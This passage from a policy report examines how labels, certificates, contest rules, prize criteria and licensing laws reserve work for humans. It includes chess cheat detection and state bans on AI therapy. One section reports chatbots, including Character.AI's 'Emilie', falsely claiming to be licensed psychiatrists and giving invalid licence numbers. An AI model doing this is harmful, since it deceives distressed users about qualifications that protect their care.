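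The Guild relies on the author's word and does not examine the manuscript for signs of AI. An author who lies breaches the licence, so the Guild can withdraw the mark and sue for its misuse. Existing trademark law gives private organisations this power, so they do not have to wait for a legislature to act. The threat mostly deters authors with a reputation to lose and has little effect on someone who publishes fifty generated books under invented names.

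Inspectors could check more thoroughly by asking for dated drafts or interviewing the author about the plot, but this would cost more, and human authors would probably end up paying. A bestselling novelist could easily afford it, but a first-time author who sells 300 copies might not be able to. The certificate would then separate successful writers from unsuccessful ones as much as it separates humans from machines. The more the certificate increases sales, the more people will be tempted to obtain it dishonestly.

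### How labels change what people believe and pay

Labels seem to affect what people think of a text more than what they do about it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) describes an experiment in which a random sample of 3,861 British adults read an article about a proposed public policy. Half saw a label attributing the article to AI. Those who saw the label rated the article as less accurate and were less interested in the policy, but were no less likely to support it.

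*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025) reports a similar result for persuasion. Its 1,601 American participants each read an AI-generated message about a policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that an expert AI model had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and didn't tell the rest who wrote it. The messages shifted opinion by almost ten percentage points on average, and the labels made no significant difference. This suggests that labels may not protect voters from AI propaganda. The result matters less if labels are meant to help people choose human work, because someone can find an AI-written argument convincing and still prefer to read one written by a person.

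It is less clear whether people will pay for that preference. In The Conversation in 2025, the economist Martin Abel described an experiment in which more than 650 people read the start of a story written by ChatGPT. Half believed that a human novelist had written it. Readers who knew that AI had written the story judged it more harshly, but they were willing to give up just as much of their fee to read the ending. One short story read online is weak evidence about the market for books, and readers already curious about an ending may behave differently from those choosing between two books in a shop. Still, the experiment suggests that surveys about preferring human art overstate what people will spend on it.

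Labelling some items can also change how people see the rest. Earlier experiments on images could not detect this, according to *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (2025), because at least one important study showed people only AI-generated pictures with misleading posts. The paper's own survey of more than 1,300 people in the United States and the EU added true claims and human-made pictures. According to a summary of the results in *Unspectacular Feed* (2026), a later paper on how to credit AI in social media, labels made people less likely to believe false claims illustrated with generated images, which is what lawmakers want. But they also made people more sceptical of true claims with labelled images, and more willing to believe false claims with human-made ones.

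The participants treated a label about origin as if it were a label about truth. For example, an old photograph of a flood with a false caption was made by a human, so no AI law requires a label on it, and the labels on other posts make it look more reliable. This weakens the case for relying on labels to fight misinformation, which is the reason legislators usually give for them, but not the case for using them to find human work, since the photograph is human work.

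### The free-speech objection

In the United States, a compulsory label must also satisfy the First Amendment, because requiring people to say something regulates their speech. California exempted satire from a law on AI content in elections only if it carried a disclaimer, and a federal court struck the law down. The disclaimer would have filled the whole screen on a phone, and the court wrote that a mandatory disclaimer "would kill the joke", as quoted in AEI's *Babylon Bee 1, California 0*. A federal court also blocked a Hawaii law that forced satirical websites to label their content, according to Standing for Freedom's *Court Blocks Hawaii Law Forcing “Fake” Labels on Satire*.

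Companies that sell things have less protection. As Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, explain, courts choose between three tests, and the choice often settles the case:

- **Strict scrutiny** is the default when a law dictates what someone must say. The government has to show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it rarely can.
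- **The *Central Hudson* test** applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest and go no further than necessary.
- **The *Zauderer* test** applies to compelled commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. They need only be reasonably related to a substantial interest and not unduly burdensome, and most laws that reach this test survive it.

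A statement that an actor in a shampoo advertisement does not exist seems factual enough to meet the *Zauderer* test, but businesses dispute how broadly that test applies. New York requires retailers to tell customers when an algorithm has used their personal data to set a price. Clark Hill's *NY Algorithmic Pricing Act Withstands First Amendment Challenge* reports that a federal court applied *Zauderer* and dismissed the National Retail Federation's (NRF) challenge to the requirement. In its appeal, NRF (2026) argues that the notice is neither purely factual nor uncontroversial, and that the law does not address deception.

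That argument about deception could matter for AI labels, since New York's rule on synthetic performers also applies to advertisements that mislead nobody. A similar doubt came up in California, where Elon Musk's company xAI challenged a law that makes AI developers publish summaries of their training data. In March 2026 a judge refused to suspend the law, but he used the stricter *Central Hudson* test, partly because the Supreme Court has applied *Zauderer* only to misleading advertising. He also warned that xAI might eventually win. The case was on appeal in June.

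Legislators can address much of this criticism by drafting labels carefully. Sokhansanj and Arnold advise them to require facts about a product rather than make companies repeat the government's opinion of it. "This performer is computer-generated" is easier to defend than "this video may deceive you". Legislators can also loosen the rules for art. The EU lets satirical and fictional works disclose deepfakes in a way that doesn't spoil the work, and New York exempts advertisements for films, games and other expressive works.

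Careful drafting helps less with political videos. A campaign is not selling anything, so its lawyers can argue that neither commercial test applies. In 2010 the Supreme Court upheld a requirement that political advertisements identify who is responsible for them, and a short factual notice about AI in paid advertisements might survive for similar reasons. American legislatures still have a stronger legal basis for requiring AI labels on product advertisements than on political videos, although undisclosed AI could do more harm in an election.

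### If nearly all work involves AI

Suppose AI has some part in almost everything people make. A phone cleans up every photograph, a word processor rewrites clumsy sentences, and translators start from a machine draft. If every use of AI required a label, nearly every item would have one, and people would learn almost nothing from it.

Legislators have excluded small edits from labelling rules, which keeps the label off ordinary holiday photographs. The EU exempts AI that assists with standard editing. In California, an analysis of SB 1000 for the State Assembly lists changes that count as minor, including cropping, sharpening, adjusting colours and removing background noise from a recording. These exclusions don't distinguish between a photograph from which someone has erased one stranger and a picture that someone generated from a prompt. California's hidden mark now records whether the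 system created the content or altered it.

The lack of a label also becomes a less reliable sign of human work as AI makes a larger share of videos. Suppose that AI makes half of all videos, that 70% of the AI videos have no label, as in the midterms, and that nobody labels a human video by mistake. About 41% of the unlabelled videos would then be AI-made. If AI made 90% of all videos, the figure would be 86%, and someone who assumed that an unlabelled video was human-made would usually be wrong.

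A certificate of human work becomes more informative under the same conditions, because it picks out a small group instead of a large one. But the issuer has to decide how much use of AI to allow. The Authors Guild can allow a spelling checker without much controversy, while a novelist who wrote every sentence after discussing each chapter with a chatbot would be a harder case. The standard has to be loose enough for more than a handful of people to qualify, yet strict enough that readers get what they thought they were paying for.

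A more detailed label could describe who did what, as film credits do. For a song, it might credit a person with the melody and AI with the vocals. Researchers know little about how people would respond to disclosures that point to the parts AI has changed, according to *Unspectacular Feed*, and most people may not read them. But the details matter because people look at labels for different reasons. A voter can't learn from a "made with AI" label whether the event in a video happened, and an actor can't learn from it whether the advertiser hired anyone.

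## Contests, prizes and charts closed to AI

Contests are probably the easiest activities to reserve for humans, because their rules already forbid competitors from using the best available means. The philosopher Bernard Suits defined games by this feature in his 1978 book *The Grasshopper*, where he called playing a game "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

In Suits's fuller version, a game starts from a goal that people can describe without mentioning the game, such as getting a ball into a hole. The rules forbid efficient ways of reaching the goal and allow less efficient ones, and players accept the rules because there would be no game without them. A golfer could drop the ball in the hole by hand but doesn't want to. A mountain climber "would refuse a helicopter ride" (New Statesman, 2019). Suits observed that outside games, people regard adding unnecessary obstacles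 as "a decidedly irrational thing to do" (quoted in The Marginalian, 2026).

Better AI therefore threatens a job more than a game. An accountant's client wants correct accounts, and once software can produce them for less, having to pay for the accountant's effort is an obstacle the client never agreed to. In chess, using an engine (a program that calculates strong moves) defeats the purpose, as taking a helicopter to the summit would for a climber. A ban on engines easily passes the test for a genuine reservation, because the stronger engines get, the more reason organisers have to ban them.

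Suits shows that a game can keep its point, but individual players may still feel that it has become pointless. Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players in history, lost a match to the AI system AlphaGo in 2016 and retired three years later, partly because even the top human player would now rank below a machine. The history of chess suggests that few players react as he did.

### Chess after the engines

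The IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Over the next few years humans drew several matches against programs running on commercially available computers, but in 2006 one of these programs clearly beat Vladimir Kramnik, then the champion. Nobody has staged a major match between a human and a computer since, and a phone can now defeat any human player.

People kept playing chess against each other. The largest chess website, Chess.com, grew from 100 million members in December 2022 to 250 million in early 2026, according to *Chess.com Reaches 250 Million Members* (2026). These are registered accounts, many surely idle, but the site also counted 23 million games between two humans on one day in February 2026. The ban on engines applies only during games, and professionals use them heavily to prepare. A player may study an opening with an engine all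 morning but must then remember it unaided.

The International Chess Federation, FIDE, treats any deliberate use of an electronic device during a game as cheating. At tournaments it relies first on physical controls, banning phones and smart glasses from the hall and treating refusal of a search as an offence. Online, where the organiser cannot search players, they may have to share their screens and keep a camera on. Chess.com uses software called Proctor to monitor its prize events for titled players. In its *State of Chess* broadcast, it said Proctor had significantly reduced cheating but gave no figures.

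### How statistical detection works

Officials also examine the moves. Engines play much better than people, so someone who secretly follows one will match its moves too often for a player with their rating (a number summarising past results). FIDE currently approves only one method of measuring this, developed by Kenneth Regan, a computer scientist at the University at Buffalo.

Regan (2025), in *Arbiters Corner April 2025*, compares the calculation to tossing a coin. A player rated about 2100, which is a strong club player, will choose the engine's favourite move about 50 times in 100. Chance moves that total up or down, typically by about five, which is the standard deviation. The z-score is the number of standard deviations between the player's result and the expected one:

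z = (actual matches − expected matches) ÷ standard deviation

If the player matches the engine 65 times, z is 15 ÷ 5 = 3. An honest player would reach a z of at least 3 about once in 750 attempts, at least 4 (70 matches) about once in 30,000, and at least 5 (75 matches) once in almost 3.5 million.

Regan uses this simple version only for screening, because players who look suspicious often turn out to have faced unusually straightforward positions, where the engine's move was easy to find. He once found a screening score of 75 for a player rated in the 1400s who had scored only four points out of nine. The full test takes hours per game and estimates how likely a player of a given rating is to choose each move in each position. It combines three measures: how often the player chose the engine's top move, how often they chose one that the engine valued equally, and how much worse their moves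 were than the best ones.

FIDE's *Fair Play Regulations* (2024) set the z-score threshold at 5.00 for games over the board and 4.25 for online games, where cheating is much more common. If a player's score is higher, FIDE presumes that the player cheated, and the player has to prove otherwise in disciplinary proceedings. If there is other evidence, such as a hidden phone, a z-score of 2.50 is enough to support the case.

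These thresholds protect honest players but miss careful cheats. Suppose a player rated 2100 consults an engine twice in each of nine games, and officials analyse 40 moves per game. An honest player would match the engine on about 180 of the 360 moves, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. The cheat would have found about half of the engine's 18 moves unaided, so the help adds about nine matches and raises the z-score by a little under 1. If the cheat would have missed all 18, the z-score would still rise by only 1.9. The result looks normal by this measure, though two good moves at critical moments may decide a game between strong players.

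Even so, the method may flag innocent players. *Computer move?*, an article by the economics consultancy Oxera, cites a study of 120,000 games played before 2005, when cheating with an engine was nearly impossible. Regan's system would have marked at least 92 of the players as suspicious. Young players are particularly at risk because they can improve faster than their ratings rise.

### Carlsen, Niemann and the cost of suspicion

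On 4 September 2022 the world chess champion, Magnus Carlsen, lost to the American teenager Hans Niemann at the Sinquefield Cup in St Louis. Carlsen withdrew from the tournament and hinted that Niemann had cheated. Niemann admitted that he had cheated in unrated online games as a teenager but denied ever cheating over the board, and he sued Carlsen, Chess.com and others for $100 million.

Regan's analysis did not support the accusation. Niemann had matched the engine on 71% of his moves, about ten percentage points more than a player of Carlsen's class usually would. But Regan told The Spectrum, his university's student newspaper, that the positions were easy to play and the model projected a 69% match.

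The parties settled the lawsuit in August 2023. According to FIDE's *Decision on the Magnus Carlsen / Hans Niemann case*, investigators found no evidence that Niemann had cheated at the tournament or in his other over-the-board events of the previous three years. The disciplinary panel cleared Carlsen of making a reckless accusation, because Niemann's confession and a report by Chess.com had given him reasonable grounds for suspicion. The panel fined Carlsen €10,000 for withdrawing without a valid reason when he could have complained confidentially. The lack of evidence is reassuring about Niemann's record as a whole, but a statistical test of a single game could not have ruled out help with one or two moves.

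In July 2026 FIDE punished Kramnik much more severely for a long series of public statements linking other players, including David Navara and the late Daniel Naroditsky, to cheating. It found him responsible for bullying and unjustified accusations and banned him for two years, with the second year suspended. It did not rule on his statistical method, which he had never fully disclosed. Before engines, an astonishing game could only add to a player's reputation, but now it can also start an investigation, so the ban on engine help burdens honest players too.

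### Correspondence chess, where engines are legal

The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) allows players to use chess engines. Players have days or weeks for each move and make it from home, so officials could not realistically keep engines out. Correspondence chess is a useful comparison with over-the-board chess, which bans engines.

The 33rd world championship final began in November 2022 with 17 players and took almost three years. Of its 136 games, 126 ended in draws. The other ten were wins awarded because one finalist, the former champion Aleksandr Dronov, had died. Tani (2025), in *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*, calls the outcome "perhaps paradoxical". The ten players who received those wins share the title. The other six also went unbeaten but finished half a point behind because they had drawn with Dronov, presumably before he died.

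The ICCF could not find 17 qualified players willing to take part in the next final, so the final started with 15. By August 2026 the players had finished 54% of the games, "unfortunately all in draws" (Tani, 2026).

Engines did not always have this much effect. Hans Berliner won the fifth championship with 12 more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field, and big winning scores were still possible in the mid-1990s, according to *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*. Some of the change comes simply from good play, since accurate chess tends to end in a draw. Fewer than a quarter of the slow games in Carlsen's five world championship matches had a winner, according to The Spectator. But finalists playing without engines still make enough mistakes to produce a champion, which is no longer true of correspondence finalists who use them.

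The ICCF's members have tried to address the high number of draws by changing the scoring. Nickel (2025), in *Not all draws are the same*, reports that around 98% of games in many tournaments are drawn and describes a trial that began that November. In the trial, a win earns five points, and a player who is ahead in material when a game is drawn gets three points to the opponent's one. The ICCF's rules committee also discussed a separate division without engines, which would have relied largely on players' honesty, but the idea did not win a majority.

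Entries for the preliminary round of the correspondence chess championship rose from 180 to 221 in 2026, so some people evidently enjoy working with an engine against opponents who do the same. However, an ICCF official says correspondence chess appeals to "no more than a few thousand worldwide".

### Prizes, shops and charts

Suits's definition fits prizes for art less well. Readers want good novels, whether or not they were hard to write, so excluding AI-written books could mean passing over one that readers would have loved. Organisers answer that a prize honours the person who made the work. Their rules are recognition rules, like copyright, and differ mainly in how much AI help they allow. The table covers the Recording Academy's *Grammy Awards Rules & Guidelines* (2026), the Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for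 99th Oscars* (2026) and SFWA's *Amended Rules for the Nebula Awards*, which honour science fiction and fantasy. It also includes policies that the music shop Bandcamp and the compilers of Sweden's official singles chart announced or applied in January 2026.

| Prize, shop or chart | How much AI it allows | Who checks |
|---|---|---|
| Grammys | Any amount, if the human contribution is "meaningful and more than de minimis" in the category entered | The Recording Academy, which can demand information and revoke an award |
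| Oscars for acting | Humans must demonstrably perform the role, with their consent | The film academy, which can ask how the film used AI |
| Oscars for writing | A human must be the author of the screenplay | The film academy, in the same way |
| Nebula Awards | None at any point in the writing | The author, who must disclose any use on accepting a nomination |
| Bandcamp | Some, but not music that AI made wholly or in substantial part | Customers report tracks, and staff can remove them on suspicion |
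| Swedish singles chart | Some, but not songs that are mainly AI-generated | The record industry body that compiles the chart |

The Grammy rule, which dates from June 2023, applies separately to each contribution. If a songwriter writes the words and melody and AI supplies the voice, the song can compete for songwriting but not for vocal performance. The Recording Academy treats samples of old recordings similarly. A song that contains a sample can win a songwriting award, but the writers of the sampled material cannot share it. The human contribution must be more than "de minimis", which means too minor to matter, so it can be quite small.

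The Oscars' rules on AI have become stricter. The Academy of Motion Picture Arts and Sciences' *Awards Rules and Campaign Promotional Regulations Approved for 98th Oscars* said that AI tools "neither help nor harm" a film's chances, and that the Academy would consider how central a human was to the creative work. New rules for actors and writers followed a year later, in May 2026, and exclude Tilly Norwood, a computer-generated performer. NPR's *Academy announces major overhaul to rules* (2026) notes that her Instagram account had said two months earlier that she couldn't wait to go to the ceremony. In other categories, voters decide how much human direction a work needs. Binns and Thomas (2026), in *Most mainstream films already use AI*, conclude that the rules will not stop film-makers from using AI. A studio that replaces its extras with generated crowds can still win best picture, and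 actors who want to prevent such replacement have to rely on their union contracts.

SFWA, the writers' association that gives the Nebula Awards, tightened its AI rule within a day. On 19 December 2025 it excluded only works written wholly by large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. Authors who had used one in part would have had to disclose it, and voters would have seen the details on the ballot. Members were furious that AI-assisted work could qualify at all, according to Jane Friedman's *Nebula Awards Prohibit LLM Use at Any Point During the Writing Process*. After two board votes, authors must still disclose any use of these models, which now disqualifies the work.

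The stricter rule makes it clearer what the award stands for, but it probably makes authors less honest about using AI. An author who admitted asking a chatbot to suggest a title risked losing a few votes under the first version, but would be ruled out under the second. An author who says nothing is unlikely to be found out. Read literally, the stricter rule treats someone who got help with a title the same as someone who generated half the book.

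Charts raise a different problem, because they are supposed to report what people listen to. In January 2026 Sweden's chart compilers excluded a folk-pop song credited to an artist called Jacub because it was mainly AI-generated, although it had topped Spotify's list in Sweden. Two months earlier, the American magazine Billboard had let an AI act called Breaking Rust top its chart of country song downloads. The Swedish policy gives human musicians more publicity but makes the chart less accurate. Bandcamp's ban doesn't have this drawback. Bandcamp's customers can buy AI music elsewhere, and many of them presumably come to support musicians, so the ban works much like a human-made certificate covering the whole shop.

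### Two photographs in the wrong category

Judges have trouble enforcing any of these rules from the finished work alone. In April 2023 the German artist Boris Eldagsen refused a Sony World Photography Award for his black-and-white portrait of two women, which had won the creative category of the open competition. He announced that he had made it with an AI image generator to test whether competitions were ready for such entries. The organisers said that he had told them about the AI before they announced the result, but that they had not understood how large a part it played. They removed the picture from their exhibition.

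A year later the photographer Miles Astray did the reverse. He entered a real photograph of a flamingo in the AI category of the 1839 Awards. The bird seemed headless because it was scratching its belly. The jury gave the picture third place and it won the public vote. Astray then revealed that it was a photograph, and the organisers disqualified him so that the prizes could go to people who had used AI.

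In both cases the truth came out because the entrant wanted it to. A separate category for AI did not help, since the judges still had to take each entrant's word for which category a picture belonged in. World Press Photo, which runs the best-known contest for news photographs, planned to admit AI-generated images to one category of its 2024 contest but dropped the plan after photographers protested. It asks finalists for the original files from their cameras, which serve as a record of where a picture came from and are much harder to fake than a signature on an entry form.

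### Mathematics and programming contests

Contests for mathematicians and programmers have had less trouble, although AI now does very well on their problems. In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems from that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. In September, an OpenAI system solved all 12 problems from the world finals of the International Collegiate Programming Contest, where the best student team solved 11.

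Neither result deprived a student of a medal, because the organisers kept the AI results out of the student rankings. Olympiad contestants work on paper in a supervised hall, and each programming team shares one computer without internet access.

Organizers of online contests cannot watch contestants in person. Since September 2024, Codeforces, which runs frequent programming competitions, has let contestants use AI to translate a problem or complete a line of code, but not to solve the problem. Its staff can compare submissions and act on complaints, but they cannot see who typed the code. Advent of Code, a popular series of programming puzzles each December, used to rank the fastest solvers in the world. Its creator, Eric Wastl, asked people not to use AI to get onto that list, but by 2024 some entrants were solving puzzles in less time than it takes to read them. He abolished the worldwide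 ranking in 2025, citing the stress it caused and attacks on the site, so AI was probably only part of the reason. Groups of friends can still keep private rankings, which work because the members trust each other.

### From contests to paid work

The bans work best where organisers control the room. Some paid work also happens in controlled rooms, such as courtrooms, operating theatres and classrooms, but much office work is closer to online chess, where Regan estimates that about one player in 50 cheats. Chess players also have good reason to report opponents they suspect, and organisers want to catch cheats. If an accountant secretly uses AI, however, the accountant saves time, the firm earns more and the client may get better accounts, so none of them has much reason to report it.

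Contestants also agree to the rules, including searches and cameras, and anyone who dislikes them can play elsewhere. When a government reserves an occupation for humans, it restricts customers who would have preferred AI. It may also have to monitor workers throughout their careers in ways that a chess player accepts for only an afternoon.

Contests differ from other work most in the value of what people produce. An Olympiad loses nothing by excluding AI, because the organisers already know the answers. A research institute that excluded AI would prove fewer theorems, and at a hospital that did so, more patients might die. The comparison with games is strongest for work where people pay for the human performance, as in sport, theatre and live music. Reserving such work for humans takes little away from audiences, but it doesn't create many jobs, since millions of people can watch the same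 few performers.

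## Jobs and professions the law keeps for people

Occupational licensing rules keep machines out of much paid work, usually without mentioning machines. About a fifth of American jobs require some formal certification, according to Rinehart. Workers who need it include physicians, architects, electricians, pharmacists and crane operators.

### How a licence excludes a machine

A licensing law defines an activity, limits it to people with a qualification, and penalises anyone else who does it. Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act, for example, makes it unlawful for "any person" to practise medicine and surgery without a valid licence. A court can order an unlicensed practitioner to stop even without proof that a patient was harmed.

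AI systems cannot meet the qualification requirements for these professions, however well they perform. A model may answer every question in a medical examination, but it cannot enrol in a medical school or complete a residency. Some laws explicitly restrict a profession to individuals, as Illinois does by defining a licensed therapist as "an individual who holds a valid license issued by this State".

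Regulators can exempt AI systems from these rules. In January 2026, Utah began a trial that lets an AI system from the company Doctronic renew some routine prescriptions without a doctor. This would ordinarily be unlicensed practice of medicine.

The number of tasks that such rules protect is hard to estimate. In *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2026), Dominski, Boes and Lee divided the work of nearly 900 American occupations into 99,157 small tasks. Three language models rated each task on, among other things, whether people keep an advantage over AI in it. The possible reasons were legal or institutional authority, trust between people, the need to be there in person, and expert judgment that is hard to put into words. A single rating covers all four reasons, so the results don't show how much work the law alone protects. One of the paper's examples suggests that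 the law may protect only a small share of the tasks even in a regulated job. Preparing a tax return involves gathering documents, computing income, entering data, reviewing the return and authorising its submission, and only the last step obviously needs someone with legal authority.

The same study offers little evidence that licences have saved jobs so far. Between early 2023 and early 2026, the number of workers under 30 in an occupation fell by about 8% for each standard deviation of increase in its exposure to AI. The losses came mostly from office support and customer service, which rarely require a licence, while the number of young workers in health care held up. But AI's ability to do health-care work also rose much less, which could explain the difference without licensing. Technical occupations also contributed little to the decline, even though computer programmers need no licence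 and had the largest rise in exposure of any occupation.

### Bans on AI therapy

Since 2025 several American states have added provisions on AI to their rules for psychotherapy. The model was Illinois's *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act*. The Act allows only licensed professionals to conduct therapy offered to the public, and expressly applies this rule to services delivered online by AI. Licensed therapists may use AI for scheduling, billing and record-keeping, but need the client's written consent if it works on recorded or transcribed sessions. They may not let it make independent therapeutic decisions, hold therapeutic conversations with clients or "detect emotions or mental states".

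*The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont, but their laws differ considerably in what they prohibit. Rhode Island copied the Illinois structure almost word for word, according to *state laws on ai therapy and mental-health chatbots* (Moen, 2026), a comparison published by an app maker. Maine likewise prohibits anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional provides it (JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update*, 2026). Tennessee restricts only advertising. The table compares five of these laws with Utah's, which permits and regulates mental-health chatbots.

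| State and year | What the law prohibits | What AI may still do | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois, 2025 | Offering therapy that no licensed professional conducts | Administrative work, notes, and treatment plans that a therapist reviews and approves | Up to $10,000 per violation |
| Nevada, 2025 | Presenting AI as a therapist or doctor, or offering a system "specifically programmed" to provide mental health care | Converse as a general-purpose chatbot that makes no such claim | Up to $15,000 per violation |
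| Utah, 2025 | Selling users' health information, or targeting advertisements from what they type | Hold mental-health conversations, after disclosing that it is not human | Up to $2,500 per violation |
| Tennessee, 2026 | Advertising AI as a qualified mental health professional | Anything else | $5,000 per violation |
| Colorado, 2026 | Presenting AI as equivalent to a therapist; therapists leaving it alone with clients | Join a live session with therapist and client, or serve as a wellness tool with a disclaimer | Professional discipline for therapists, consumer protection law for companies |
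| Vermont, 2026 | Companies offering mental health services that no professional provides | Assist a professional who reviews and approves the services | Consumer protection law, including private lawsuits |

Most of these laws look like safety rules. The Illinois legislature wanted to protect the public from "unregulated" AI systems, and Vermont's wanted to prevent psychological harm, including suicide. Those reasons would weaken if an AI therapist proved safer than a human one. But the Illinois Act has no procedure for showing that a system is safer, so in practice it works as an exclusion rule with no end date.

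Vermont's law comes closer to actually reserving work for humans. The Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) includes "a nonlicensed or noncertified psychotherapist" among the professionals who may provide mental health services. A company may therefore offer clients an unlicensed human psychotherapist but not an AI system on its own, however well tested. It can use software that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has cleared only if a human professional prescribes or recommends it.

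### The same conversation, sold as wellness

When a chatbot does what a therapist might do, whether its owner has broken the law depends largely on what the owner calls the product. For example, if someone says they lie awake dreading work, the chatbot might ask what they fear will happen, suggest looking for evidence against that fear, and offer a breathing exercise.

Colorado's *House Bill 26-1195* exempts coaching, journaling, mood monitoring, breathing exercises and "other wellness tools" if they don't diagnose or treat mental health disorders and carry a conspicuous notice that they are no substitute for clinical care. A chatbot's owner can probably qualify by adding the notice and not naming any disorder, without otherwise changing the conversation. Tennessee only requires the owner not to claim that the chatbot can act as a qualified professional.

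The Illinois Act is harder to interpret. It defines therapy as services to "diagnose, treat, or improve" someone's mental health, and an app that helps people worry less arguably improves it. But the Act exempts publicly available self-help materials that "do not purport to offer therapy", and its definition of therapeutic communication covers only clinical or professional settings. A court would have to decide whether a chatbot that answers each user individually counts as self-help material. Nevada's law might not cover a general-purpose chatbot because nobody "specifically programmed" it to provide mental health care, even though it could hold the same conversation as a chatbot programmed for that purpose.

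These distinctions also favor companies that make vague claims over companies that test their products. A company that runs clinical trials and advertises that its chatbot treats depression breaks the Illinois law unless a licensed therapist conducts the treatment, while a competitor that tests nothing and promises "better days" has a good argument that it complies. Seriously ill users may not notice the difference, in which case the law mainly reserves the word "therapy" for humans.

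Federal law may close part of the gap. The FDA regulates medical devices according to their intended use, and the law firm Cooley (2026) notes that a chatbot that performs diagnosis or treatment could raise the question of whether it is a medical device. State laws on companion chatbots cover more ordinary conversation. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) finds that these laws commonly focus on crisis protocols, protection of minors, disclosure of AI and bans on misrepresenting licensed services. Nine of the twelve take effect only in 2027. The laws would protect a distressed user better than an argument about the word "wellness", but they still allow chatbots to do the work.

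### Chatbots accused of unlicensed practice

Pennsylvania has tried using its ordinary medical licensing law against a chatbot. According to *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. Character Technologies, Inc* (2026), which the Pennsylvania Department of State filed on 1 May, an investigator opened a free account on Character.AI, where users talk to invented characters. He chose "Emilie", whose profile read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." He told her that he felt sad, empty and tired. Emilie mentioned depression, offered to book an assessment, and agreed that it was within her remit as a doctor to decide whether medication might help. When asked about Pennsylvania, she said she was licensed there and gave an invalid licence number.

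The state sued the company because a character in an app cannot be a defendant. It argues that the company practises medicine by letting a character present itself as a doctor, and it wants a court order to stop this. According to Cooley, claiming to hold a licence may be enough on its own to show unlawful practice. That would make the case easier to prove. But companies could also avoid future cases more easily, because a character that denies being a doctor could still give the same advice about low mood.

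*As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI* (White, 2026) reports that chatbots on five other websites, including Replika and Talkie, also gave a journalist false Pennsylvania licence numbers when prompted. In some cases the journalist had to create the doctor by writing a description of the character. The companies could argue that the user had asked for fiction, but that defence is weaker for a ready-made psychiatrist like Emilie, which had about 45,500 user interactions.

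In a test case for the legal profession, Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sued OpenAI in a federal court in Illinois on 4 March 2026. The insurer alleges that ChatGPT practiced law without a license by helping a former disability claimant try to reopen a settled case against it and file dozens of meritless motions. It wants $300,000 in compensation and $10 million in punitive damages, according to *OpenAI Sued for Unauthorized Practice of Law via ChatGPT*.

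Whatever the court decides, the dispute shows a weakness in Rinehart's argument that a superintelligent lawyer is of little use while a human lawyer must file the motion. The claimant had no lawyer, and American courts generally let people represent themselves, so clients can file the papers themselves. Companies usually cannot appear in court without a lawyer, so the requirement for a human lawyer still protects those who act for companies.

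### Free speech and the talking professions

Licensing laws also face free-speech challenges when the licensed work is producing or communicating information. In North Carolina, the state board that licenses surveyors told Michael Jones, a drone photographer, to stop selling aerial maps because he had no surveyor's licence. He argued that making maps was protected speech. A federal trial court ruled for the board, and an appeals court agreed in 2024, treating the work as professional conduct that involved speech only incidentally.

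Rinehart cites the trial court's ruling as a sign that courts will not help to automate licensed work. The ruling is indirect evidence, since Jones was a person and the judges did not have to consider whether a machine could survey land. But it suggests that a company selling maps made entirely by AI would struggle to avoid the licensing requirement by calling the maps speech.

The U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026) is more favourable to people whose work is talking. Kaley Chiles, a licensed counsellor who used only conversation, challenged Colorado's ban on "conversion therapy" for minors (attempts to change their sexual orientation or gender identity). On 31 March the Court ruled 8–1 that applying the ban to her discriminated based on viewpoint, because counsellors could affirm a client's identity but not help a client who wanted to change it. The Court held that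 calling her words "treatment" did not turn them into conduct, so the lower courts should have applied a much stricter test.

States will have to defend their chatbot laws under the reasoning of this case, although it did not involve AI. Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote for the majority that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with a practitioner's qualifications rather than opinions. The Illinois Act fits that description reasonably well, since it depends on who conducts the therapy. But Gorsuch also found that the first state bill to license counsellors apparently dates only from 1976, too recent in his view to establish a historical tradition. Colorado had conceded that unlicensed life coaches could lawfully give the advice it wanted to forbid Chiles to give.

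Justice Elena Kagan agreed with the result but wrote separately that a law regulating therapists' speech without favouring a viewpoint would raise "a different and more difficult question". Such laws might not need to pass the strictest test. AI therapy bans are probably laws of this kind, because they apply whatever opinion the chatbot expresses. Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, the lone dissenter, would have given states wide power over medical treatment, even when a professional delivers it only in words.

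Courts have also not settled whether a chatbot's output is constitutionally protected speech, or whose speech it would be. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to treat chatbot output as speech at an early stage of a lawsuit against Character Technologies over a teenager's death. If other courts decide differently, companies might assert their own right to speak or their users' right to listen.

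Under current law, states are safest when they prohibit false claims, because fraud is one of the few kinds of speech they have long been free to punish. A ban on offering therapy is more open to constitutional challenge, and a ban on expressing empathy to someone in distress would be even more so. But a law against false claims also reserves the least for humans. A licence protects a profession more firmly when its members do more than talk. Psychiatrists, for example, can prescribe drugs, and a pharmacist will refuse a prescription from the chatbot Emilie. Therapists who only talk, tutors and many financial advisers have no comparable power to protect them.

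### Teachers and Italy's intellectual professions

California's Assembly Bill 2370, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in 2024, requires the instructor of record for a community college course to be a person who meets the minimum qualifications for faculty. AI may still help with teaching. The law avoids most of the free-speech problem because it regulates the courses a public college can offer under a teacher's name, not what a student can learn from a chatbot at home.

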